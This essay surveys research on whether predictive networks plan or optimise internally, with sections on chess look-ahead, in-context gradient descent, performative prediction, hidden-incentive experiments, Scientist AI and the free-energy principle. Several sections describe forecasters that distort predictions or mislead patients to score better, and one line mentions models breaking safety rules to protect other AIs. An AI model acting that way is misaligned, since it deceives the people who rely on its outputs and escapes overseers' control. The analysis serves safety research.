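The evidence for look-ahead is clearer over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continue with "an accountant". Choosing "an" requires some information about the next word. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". In the larger model, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the model worse at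 choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of the models' errors. Multiplying random features didn't help. Blocking all indirect routes through the network made the effect much weaker, so a built-in link between "accountant" and "an" doesn't fully explain it.

None of this shows a search. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model used "habit" instead, but removing the top entry from any list of probabilities would also promote the next one. None of these studies ran a better test, which would leave "rabbit" alone and change only the model's estimate of how good a line ending in it could be. If the model then switched to "habit", it would be comparing candidates by a score.

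Next-word training may not explain all of these results, because the Claude models were also trained on human preferences. Maar and colleagues found evidence of planning in models without instruction tuning, so prediction alone seems to be enough for some planning, although scores tended to rise after instruction tuning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-word training only weakly encourages planning because it always supplies the true preceding text. A model that would have written "a" still receives "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so failing to plan raises its training loss only slightly. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, by contrast, the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

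### Look-ahead in game-playing networks

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaGo, combines a search program with a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network has 109 million parameters, picks a move in a single run, and still plays very strongly.

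The network was trained on games that an earlier version had played using the search program. For each position, it was trained to predict how often the program had explored each move in its search for a winning one. In Millidge's terms, this is amortised optimisation. It could produce either a network that predicts the search results without searching or one that does some of the searching itself.

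Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace one square's activations at a time with those from a slightly altered board. Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in this puzzle) had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. In the tenth layer, the average effect was enough to lower the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Sixty-one squares were neither altered on the board nor directly involved in the first or third move, and the largest effect among them would lower the probability only to about 37%.

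The researchers also found an attention head that often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in that head to zero would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, at least in difficult positions with a single best line. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this with 609 puzzles, using positions where the network gave each of two good moves a probability of about one half. Patching the first-move square of one line made the network favour the other line, and patching the third-move square often did the same. Cruz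 also found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves.

Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. It does seem to represent more than one, but the patching result is weaker evidence than it looks that the network compares them. The softmax makes the probabilities of all the moves add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. If there are only two moves and their scores are equal, lowering one score by 1 raises the other move's probability from 50% to 73%, even if the network worked out the two scores separately. To test for search, we would have to find the network's evaluation of where each line leads, change only that, and see whether the first move switches. Cruz grants that sophisticated pattern matching could still explain the behaviour, and suggests testing the network on chess with slightly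 different rules. A learned pattern could mislead the network there, while a general method of looking ahead should be easier to adapt.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They worked out which move the same network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first, but the final layer ranked another move above it. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, and a probe could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move.

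The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. When they steered it to put less weight on threats from the opponent, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, similar steering raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network then failed some puzzles it had solved before. When the researchers ran the original search on the failed puzzles, it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training objective did not cause the failures. The preference for safety is therefore probably a shortcut that works in ordinary games but overrides the look-ahead in unusual positions.

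In 97% of the failed puzzles, the network gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move it chose. This counts against the idea that it picks moves by searching with its own evaluations, because even a one-move search comparing those two positions would nearly always have picked the correct move.

For comparison, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent trained on rewards to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The agent was a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself, and its designers had not given it an explicit world model. The researchers identified concepts in its activations that would be useful for planning, and found that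 the agent formed internal plans for pushing boxes to their targets. They could change its behaviour by altering those plans.

This is stronger than look-ahead along a single forced line, since the plan guides a whole series of actions. But changing a plan and seeing the agent follow the new one doesn't show how it chose the original. To identify a search, we would want to see rival routes for the same box, and see the agent switch when one is made to look longer or blocked. Rewards for success gave the Sokoban agent a direct incentive to plan, so the result shows what training can produce in a network but not what prediction alone produces.

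### Gradient descent inside a network

The most literal candidate for optimisation inside a predictor comes from work on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on those examples.

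Suppose the prompt contains two examples, one with input 1 and output 2 and the other with input 2 and output 4, and the network must predict the output for input 3. We can fit the rule y = wx by starting with w = 0 and reducing half the sum of the squared errors. With a step size of 0.1, the first step changes w by 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the prediction for 3 is 3. A simplified attention layer can get the same number by multiplying each example's output by the product of that example's input and the new input, then adding the results and scaling the total, which gives 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. Further layers can take further steps, moving the prediction to 4.5, then 5.25, and closer to the right answer of 6.

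This could be done by setting the weights by hand. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained attention layers on families of such problems, compared them with gradient descent, and found that the trained networks used a somewhat faster variant of it. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (2023), a second paper by von Oswald and others, applied the term "mesa-optimisation" to this kind of finding.

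There are three good reasons not to extend the result to ordinary language models. First, the construction omits the softmax that real attention layers use. Second, Jenner and colleagues point out that work of this kind uses simple domains and models trained specifically for research, on tasks that a single simple algorithm can solve. Third, the gradient step above sums a contribution from each example, so the order of the examples doesn't affect it, but reordering the examples in a real prompt can change a language model's answer.

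*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a rival explanation from Xie and colleagues, who argue that a model uses the examples to infer which task it faces. Given three countries and their capitals, it may recognise a task it met many times in training and not need to fit a new rule. We could test this by giving the model examples of a relation that its training text is very unlikely to contain. A model that only recognises familiar tasks should fail, while one that fits rules should improve with more examples. Researchers can also check whether predictions in the intermediate layers approach the answer step by step. They need more than the final output because other methods of fitting a line can give nearly the same answer.

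Even in the small research models, it is debatable whether the network represents an objective. The layer computes only the step for squared error. A general optimiser can take a new objective, but this layer has no setting that would make it reduce the sum of absolute errors instead. The step for absolute errors uses only the sign of each error, so the layer's weighted sum would be wrong. The layer is more like the Newton's method program for 1/√x, which moves towards a minimum without calculating the quantity it is minimising. Whether this counts as internal search depends on how strictly we read the 2019 definition.

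A more important objection for safety is that this optimisation does not steer anything outside the network. It reduces the error on a few examples in the prompt by changing only activations, which have no further use once the network produces its prediction. If something in the outside world then goes differently, the layer does nothing to correct it. Most functions are safe to minimise, and people who worry about mesa-optimisers mostly worry about objectives that concern events in the world.

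The layer is still optimising in some sense, because a standard that excluded it would also exclude the gradient descent that trains a network to predict a fixed dataset. The experiments show that a network without loops can run several steps of an optimisation procedure in a single pass, which Millidge had expected to be hard. They are not evidence that the network has aims.

### Predictors that model optimisers

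A predictor may also run an optimisation because the source of its data does. Much of the text used to train language models records people pursuing goals, such as choosing chess moves or fixing bugs. One way to predict a strong player's next move in a new position is to carry out some of the same thinking as the player. Leela's network is the clearest example, since it learned to predict a search program and developed its own look-ahead.

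In such a case, the goal belongs to the player whose moves the model is predicting. We could check this by changing the player. If the game so far shows a beginner who keeps losing pieces, a good predictor should assign a high probability to another blunder, even if its activations contain the best move. A network with its own aim of winning would favour the best move regardless of who was playing. But predicting a harmful agent's actions can still lead to harm if somebody carries them out.

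The decision transformer uses this kind of prediction to choose actions. It is a network trained on records of an agent's play, including how well each game turned out. Given the current situation and a desired result, such as a win, it predicts what the agent would do next in a game that ended that way. A program carries out the predicted action and repeats the process. A comment on *On Goal-Models*, an essay that treats goals as models of how one wants the world to be, calls this a good toy model of an agent that acts by inference. The decision transformer has no utility function and its beliefs never change, yet it performs decently and needs little computation.

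The network, program and game form a loop that can steer towards a win, and a user can make it aim for a different result by changing one input. The network itself may never compare two moves. It could be using a shortcut, having learned only which moves tend to appear in winning games. It also gives each move the probability that the move had among games with the requested result, so it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to produce that result.

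One known failure is confounding, which happens when something missing from the records affected both the action and the result. Suppose experienced card players bet heavily when they hold a strong hand and fold when they hold a weak one, and the records show the bets but not the cards. Every winning game contains a heavy bet, so a decision transformer told to win will bet heavily every time, even with weak cards, as if betting caused the wins. In the records, heavy bets were mostly a sign of good cards. To prevent this error, the records would have to include everything that affected both the players' choices and the result.

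The other failure comes from wrong assumptions about the model's own future actions. Suppose a game begins with a choice between left and right, and the recorded players chose each half the time. Going left wins 60% of games, whatever the player does next. Going right guarantees a win if the player then makes one particular move, but the recorded players made that move only 20% of the time. Left was therefore the first move in .3 / (.3 + .1), or 75%, of the winning games, and a decision transformer conditioned on winning goes left at the same rate.

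This is a mistake, because the decision transformer would play the next move better than the recorded players did. Every winning game on the right contains the correct move, so after going right and being conditioned again on winning, it would choose that move every time. It could therefore win every game by going right, but it does so only 25% of the time because its first prediction is based on the recorded players' poor later moves. It wins 60% of the other games, so its overall win rate is .75 × .6 + .25 × 1, or 70%. According to the comment on *On Goal-Models*, a full correction would amount to searching the tree of possible games, which can take a lot of computation.

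## Predictors that influence what they predict

A predictor can affect the world without a hidden search, as the bank forecaster example showed. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) describes a powerful forecasting system whose makers want only accuracy. If it forecasts that stocks will rise, investors buy and stocks rise, so the forecast scores well even if prices would otherwise have fallen. The system ends up interfering with the world in ways nobody intended.

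### Whether the predictor has to model itself

John Maxwell, in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), argued that a predictive system wouldn't make self-fulfilling forecasts by default. Its world model might include a box on a desk that makes accurate forecasts, but the system would treat the box like any other object. It also couldn't use its own forecast as an input, because it would still be computing that forecast. So it would have no reason to search for a forecast that comes true because people believe it.

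One objection is that a network that has to represent the box could end up modelling itself. Training tends to favour simple networks, and the network could save space by reusing its own prediction machinery to represent the box. Maxwell replied that a network doesn't automatically know how it works, just as people don't understand neuroscience merely because they have brains.

Self-fulfilling forecasts can also arise without self-knowledge. Suppose a man often asks the system what he will do next and tends to do what it predicts. His behaviour becomes slightly more regular, the system learns the regularity, and its forecasts of him become more accurate. No part of the system searches for this result. Or suppose the system assumes that the box on the desk always gives whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. To predict the box accurately, it works out that forecast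 and outputs it, and because the box's output is the system's own, this makes the assumption true.

Training can have the same effect. If developers score networks' forecasts against outcomes that those forecasts influenced, and keep the best networks, they will favour networks whose forecasts come true, whether or not those networks represent themselves. Training only on old data and then freezing the network avoids this selection pressure. The training method therefore matters at least as much as whether the network has a concept of itself.

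### Honest forecasts can score worse

A performative prediction changes the outcome it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the term to Perdomo and colleagues, who adapted it from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", changes the world instead of describing it. The change can make the prediction wrong. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) mentions a system that warns drivers of collisions. If it works well, the drivers brake and the collisions it predicted don't happen.

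A prediction is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if it equals the true probability of the event once it has been made. This broad definition includes a correct forecast of tomorrow's sunrise, even though the forecast doesn't affect the sun. Fixed points are a natural standard of honesty because people can rely on them when making decisions.

Forecasters are usually scored with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which reporting their true belief gives them a better expected score than any other report. Squared error and surprisal have this property, but only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

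Suppose a forecast of p makes the event happen with probability q = 0.2 + 0.6p. The only fixed point, where p = q, is 0.5. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from q.

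| Forecast p | True probability q | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the worst expected penalty. Forecasting 0 or 1 gives up some accuracy but makes the event easier to predict, which more than makes up for the loss. Scoring by surprisal has a similar effect, but it rules out 0 and 1 because an event that was given no chance would have infinite surprisal. The best forecasts are then about 0.17 and 0.83, for which the true probabilities are about 0.30 and 0.70. Their expected surprisal is 0.96 bits, compared with 1 bit for the honest forecast.

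In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied a forecaster that knows how its forecasts affect outcomes and chooses the forecast with the best expected score. They showed that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only fixed point isn't the best-scoring forecast, even when the forecast's influence is dampened. If the relationship between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a suitably smooth range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0.

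They also proved limits on the error when there are two outcomes and forecasts are scored by squared error. Suppose that moving the forecast moves the true probability by at most L times as much. The best-scoring forecast is then at most L/2 away from the true probability. If L is below 1, it is also at most L/(2(1 − L)) away from the fixed point. For example, suppose the fixed point is 0.7 and the true probability moves 0.3 times as much as the forecast. The best-scoring forecast is 0.85, which makes the true probability 0.745. The error of 0.105 is within the limit of 0.15, but it could easily affect a decision.

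When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. But to keep the error small under a given influence, the rule has to make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might be inaccurate over much of the range. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the influence is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and squared error, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

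Some situations have several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts a run on a bank. If it forecasts a run with probability p, the true probability in their formula is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the true probability. Squared error gives the same expected penalty, 0.09, at 10% and 90%, though these outcomes are very different for depositors. A forecaster free to choose any number would do better by forecasting a run with certainty, because the true probability would then be about 95% and the expected penalty 0.054.

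Some prediction problems have no fixed point, meaning that no forecast stays accurate once people respond to it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised example in which officials impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. Distancing always prevents the cases, so any forecast above one half is wrong. Any other forecast is also wrong, because without distancing many cases are certain. No forecast is accurate because the officials' response changes abruptly at one half. If the true probability changed continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast would match the probability that resulted from it.

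### How the training signal reaches the forecast

A forecaster that chooses its forecast p to minimise its expected penalty behaves very differently from one that only corrects its errors, even if both use squared error. In the earlier example, the event has probability 0.2 + 0.6p, so if both forecasters start at 0.6, the true probability is 0.56. The error-correcting forecaster lowers its forecast because the event happens slightly less often than predicted. The score-minimising forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which falls as p rises above 0.5, so it raises its forecast until it reaches 1.

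The corrector treats the observed frequency as given and does not account for how its own forecast affected it. If it adopts the latest frequency each time, a first forecast of 0.9 leads to 0.74, then 0.644, then 0.586, approaching the fixed point at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated gradient descent of this kind also reaches fixed points under suitable conditions. A prediction market ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight.

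Correction doesn't remove the influence. In the bank example, a corrector that starts a little below 60% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts a little above drifts up to 90%. The bank's future could depend on an arbitrary first forecast. But the corrector isn't favouring either result, and if someone changed the public's reaction, it would follow the new frequencies wherever they led. The score-chooser uses its influence to get a lower penalty. By the standard of steering, only the second is optimising the outcome, though both have the same loss function and both affect the world. (Active inference, a theory of agents, treats acting to confirm predictions as the normal case.)

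We can't tell from the loss function alone whether training will reward influence. We also have to know whether the score used to select forecasts or networks depends on the forecasts' own effects.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues tested how the choice of training method affects this. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, even if the loss stays the same.

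In the simplest test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best guess for both was always zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one made the other exactly zero on the next step, and therefore perfectly predictable. This added at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but lowered the error later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never guessed this way, because each update reduced only the current error.

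The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often began to manipulate the second number. No learner had to plan this, because one that had guessed above 0.5 on one step could have a very low error on the next, when the program was choosing which learners to copy.

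The researchers found the same problem in a game where an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point immediately and gains a full point on the next turn. They set the agent to care only about its immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training often produced cooperation anyway. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, also produced it in three of five runs, without using a population. The Q-learning agent usually repeated its last move, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated before. It then credited that reward to its current move instead of the previous one.

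As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next to arrive. This mostly worked in the two simple tests, although in one setting ten learners still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training there, but it also changed users' interests more. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, it caused larger shifts only where accuracy was above about 60%, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive. The researchers built the influence into these simulations, so the results show that a training method can exploit such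 an opportunity, but not how often real recommenders provide one.

Later experiments in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) deliberately made the training signal depend on the predictor's influence. They studied forecasts of what would happen under each of several actions. These conditional forecasts don't fully avoid performative prediction, because the forecaster can still influence which action people take. In the Covid-19 example, officials could ask for the number of cases with distancing and without it. Neither answer would depend on what the forecaster said, but the answers could affect whether people distance.

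Suppose one treatment cures half of patients and another cures a quarter. If a forecaster gives accurate cure rates for both, the patient takes the better treatment, and the forecaster's expected surprisal is 1 bit. If it instead gives a false rate of 20% for the better treatment and the accurate 25% for the other, the patient takes the worse one, and the expected surprisal falls to 0.81 bits. The outcome doesn't expose the false rate, because the patient never tries the better treatment.

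Hudson proposes giving each of two forecasters its own score minus the other's. Steering the patient to a more predictable treatment then helps both equally, so neither gains. If one lies about the better treatment, the other can win by telling the truth. The proof assumes that both know the true probabilities. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without this competition became very accurate about the actions that users took, but their overall accuracy eventually dropped sharply and the benefit to users stopped growing. With competition, overall accuracy and the benefit to users kept improving. Competition and cutting the training signal that ran through the user's choice each reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

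Hudson lists several ways the problem could arise even if no training signal passes through the prediction's influence on the outcome. A network might contain a search that compares forecasts by their expected score. Developers or the market might keep the forecasters that perform best. A network trained only on historical data might start using its influence once it detects that it has some. Blocking the training signal therefore removes one cause but doesn't prove that the trained network is harmless.

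### A Predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI proposal is intended to block these routes. They argue that its "Predictor" can predict the behaviour of agents and the effects of its own forecasts without selecting forecasts for their effects.

This depends partly on the data. An ordinary language model learns to continue what people write, so it may pick up their drives as well as their knowledge. *AI Safety* suggests that this could explain some misbehaviour in current models, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs. In the proposal, a program would label each training record as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or a statement by a particular source. For example, the record "The Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" is true even though the claim is false. The Predictor must also estimate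 whether the claim is true, so it has to explain why people say things instead of only imitating them. The same would apply to a record of someone stating a goal.

The second part is the training, which targets the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed set of data. Developers are not allowed to reward the model for what its answers bring about, or to choose between versions by how well they did after deployment. The second restriction rules out the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues tested. Developers are allowed to add later outcomes to the data for a new training run. In the worked example, a series of such runs would behave like the corrector and move towards 0.5. But if customers abandoned companies whose deployed forecasts scored badly, models could still be selected by their performance after deployment, even though the developers had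 avoided doing so.

The third part concerns publication. The Predictor estimates how likely an event is if a forecast q is published, and a separate program looks for a q that matches the estimate. For the bank, it would find 10%, 60% and 90%, and could pick 10% under a written rule that favours less harm. If no q matches, the program can publish the closest one or nothing. It also withholds any forecast that, by the Predictor's estimate, would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. So the whole system may well steer the world, but it does so in code that people can inspect.

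Bengio and colleagues also express the Predictor's lack of a stake in outcomes as a symmetry, meaning that swapping future outcomes the prior treats as equivalent should make no difference to training. In their example, a number moves up or down at random, and the forecasts influence its direction. A Predictor with this symmetry couldn't drive the number to +5 from both above and below, because it would have to treat −5 the same way. It could still hold the number at 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The ideal posterior has this symmetry, but a partly trained Predictor may not.

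The main theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too far even with the safeguard in place. All the Predictors that random initialisation could produce are grouped by how well they fit the training target. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a group. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a thousand.

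The proof is short, and the strength of the result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because coordinated errors are rare. Their example is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a hidden optimiser inside the network could cause all 10,000 errors, so the calculation is little help in assessing the case that worries people most. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They reply that such an optimiser would either show up in the Predictor's explanations or have to keep up a rare and disadvantageous pattern of errors. They accept that some of a network's knowledge might never appear in words.

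They argue that C should be small because training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if whatever makes a network accurate also tends to make it dangerous. Nobody can currently calculate C or R directly, and sampling the important groups would be extremely hard because random initialisation almost never produces an accurate network. Finding dangerous Predictors through a deliberate search could refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

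The proposal also sets requirements for the labelling program without including a finished one, and it gives no experimental evidence that the Predictor would learn the difference between truth and what people say in areas with few established facts. The posterior has to identify the relevant dangers from the available data, and many individually acceptable answers could together cause serious harm. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors. The proposal is best read as a precise statement of what developers would have to establish, with a plausible case for some of it.

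### Goal agnosticism

An earlier idea, goal agnosticism, reaches a similar conclusion with less change to how developers build language models. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* calls a system goal agnostic if it has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its input, and if a random sample of its behaviour is very unlikely to be a dangerous optimiser that resists correction.

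The second condition is needed because the first is too weak. Imagine a machine with a switch that activates either InertBot, which does nothing, or DevilBot, which tries to cause the worst possible outcome. The machine has no fixed preference about the world, since its behaviour depends on the switch, but one of its two settings is disastrous. A language model's prompt is like a switch with a vast number of positions, and the *FAQ* argues that hardly any of them produce a DevilBot. But a prompt can still make the model simulate an agent with goals, and a powerful predictor prompted to continue only catastrophic plans will produce them.

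The weakness of this argument is that people don't choose prompts at random. They want capable help with difficult tasks, and the prompts that get it may be much more likely than random ones to produce a capable agent with goals of its own. The reply is that a broad predictor also infers what its users mean, so they can ask for help without specifying a goal for it to pursue at all costs. The author gives about a 70% chance that some roughly goal-agnostic designs could provide strongly superhuman abilities in a useful way.

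Both proposals include an argument that dangerous cases are rare, but for goal agnosticism the cases are behaviours that one trained model can produce, while for the theorem of Bengio and colleagues they are models that training can produce. Goal agnosticism also allows imitation of people as a source of useful behaviour, which the Scientist AI design is meant to avoid. Accuracy and a lack of goals don't determine which forecast to publish when several would be honest. A perfectly calibrated predictor could tell the bank's depositors 10% or 90%, and unless someone has written a rule for choosing, which one it gives may depend on an accident of training.

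## The free-energy principle and how it is derived

The bank forecaster could lower its surprisal in two ways, by forecasting more accurately or by making the outcome easier to predict. Under the free-energy principle, both are parts of one process. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the principle, according to which we can describe any system that stays distinct from its surroundings as minimising variational free energy. Active inference, a theory of how agents choose actions, grew out of the same work and uses a related quantity. People often conflate the two, but active inference needs assumptions that aren't part of the principle.

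### Variational free energy

Variational free energy depends on an observation o, a generative model p and a belief q. The belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states s that might have caused the observation, and it may be wrong. The formula is

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s, o)]

where E_q means an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief. Since p(s, o) equals p(o) times p(s|o), we can rewrite this as

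F = −ln p(o) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s|o))

The first term is surprisal, and the second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the belief from the exact Bayesian posterior. Since a divergence can't be negative, F is never smaller than surprisal, and it equals surprisal when the belief matches the posterior.

Suppose a room is warm with a prior probability of 0.8. A thermometer reads "high" with probability 0.9 if the room is warm and 0.2 if it is cold. The total probability of a high reading is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so its surprisal is −ln 0.76, or 0.27 nats (one nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). By Bayes' rule, a high reading makes the probability of "warm" 0.72/0.76, or 0.95. If the belief is 50/50 instead, F is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.72) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.04), or 1.08. Of this, 0.27 is surprisal and 0.81 is the penalty for the wrong belief. If the belief matches the exact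 Bayesian result, the penalty is zero and F is 0.27.

F is also the sum of complexity and inaccuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the belief from the prior, and inaccuracy is the average surprisal of the observation if the belief is right.

| Belief that the room is warm | Complexity | Inaccuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| 95% (exact) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

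Being certain that the room is warm explains the reading best, but it moves further from the prior than one reading justifies.

When there are too many hidden states to calculate surprisal exactly, we can still compute F for a conveniently chosen family of beliefs and reduce it step by step. Machine-learning researchers use the negative of F, which they call the evidence lower bound.

Changing the belief can lower F only as far as the surprisal, so to go lower the system needs a different observation. Suppose the belief is 95% "warm" but the thermometer reads "low", which has probability 0.1 in a warm room and 0.8 in a cold one. F is then 2.28. Revising the belief to the exact answer, 33% "warm", reduces F to 1.43. If the system instead keeps its belief and heats the room until the thermometer reads "high" again, F falls to 0.27. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough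 and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that action lowers F only through the inaccuracy term, by making observations fit what the system already believes.

### From the brain to any persisting thing

Friston's early papers were about the brain. In 2005 he proposed a theory of the cortex based on predictive coding, in which each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives the prediction errors back. Papers in 2006 and 2010 extended this to action and presented free energy as a unifying principle for neuroscience. According to Millidge and colleagues, the argument was still informal. An animal has to stay within a narrow range of states, such as a body temperature near 37 degrees, so it has to keep its average surprisal low. It can't compute surprisal directly but could compute free energy, so Friston proposed that brains minimise free energy instead.

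In 2013 he restated the argument using the mathematics of random physical systems and applied it to anything with a certain kind of boundary, whether or not it has a brain. He developed this version at length in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019). The word "particular" in the title is a play on "particle", his word for anything with such a boundary.

The direction of the argument also changed. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) note that many biological theories describe what things must do in order to exist. They instead ask what things must do if they exist. They compare the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which we can use to calculate the path of a particular throw but which doesn't explain how to throw a ball. In their view, an experiment could refute a specific model built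 with the principle, but no experiment could refute the mathematical principle itself.

### The derivation from a steady state

The derivation starts with a system whose state x changes according to

dx/dt = f(x) + noise

Here f(x), called the flow, is the average direction and speed of change at x. For example, suppose x is a room's temperature in degrees above 20, and the flow is −0.5x degrees per hour. A room at 22 degrees then cools at 1 degree per hour on average, while draughts and sunshine randomly lower or raise its temperature.

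Eventually, the probability of finding the room at each temperature stops changing, and the distribution it settles into is called the steady-state density. With noise of a suitable strength, this is a bell curve centred on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The surprisal of x is then x²/2 plus a constant, and its slope is x. The flow is therefore −0.5 times the slope of surprisal, so on average the room moves toward temperatures with lower surprisal.

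That is true by construction, because the flow and the noise produced the steady-state density and we have only rewritten the flow in terms of that density. The same rewriting works for systems with many variables, except that the flow may have a second part, which circulates at constant surprisal. Millidge and colleagues give the example of constantly stirring a cup of coffee in which the cream is already fully mixed. The liquid keeps moving, but the concentration of cream stays the same everywhere.

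This step assumes that the future depends only on the present state, although we can include memory by counting it as part of the state. The noise has to be Gaussian (bell-shaped), added to the flow, and independent from one instant to the next. The derivation also assumes that a steady state exists for both the thing and its surroundings. Organisms age and die, so they meet this condition at best approximately and for a limited time.

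We divide the variables into four groups. For a bacterium, the external states are its surroundings, the sensory states are the cell surface, the active states include the filaments that move the surface, and the internal states are the rest of the cell's contents. External states may directly influence sensory states but not active or internal ones. Internal states may directly influence active states but not sensory or external ones. Influence can therefore run in a loop, from the surroundings to the surface, the interior, the filaments and back to the surroundings. This division is an assumption about which variables affect which, and it doesn't follow from the existence of a steady state.

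The sensory and active states must together form a Markov blanket, which means that once we know them, the internal and external states carry no further information about each other. In the thermometer example, suppose a relay inside a heater copies the reading correctly 90% of the time. If we know only that the relay registers "high", the probability that the room is warm rises from 0.8 to 0.93. But if we know that the thermometer itself reads "high", the probability is 0.95 whatever the relay registers.

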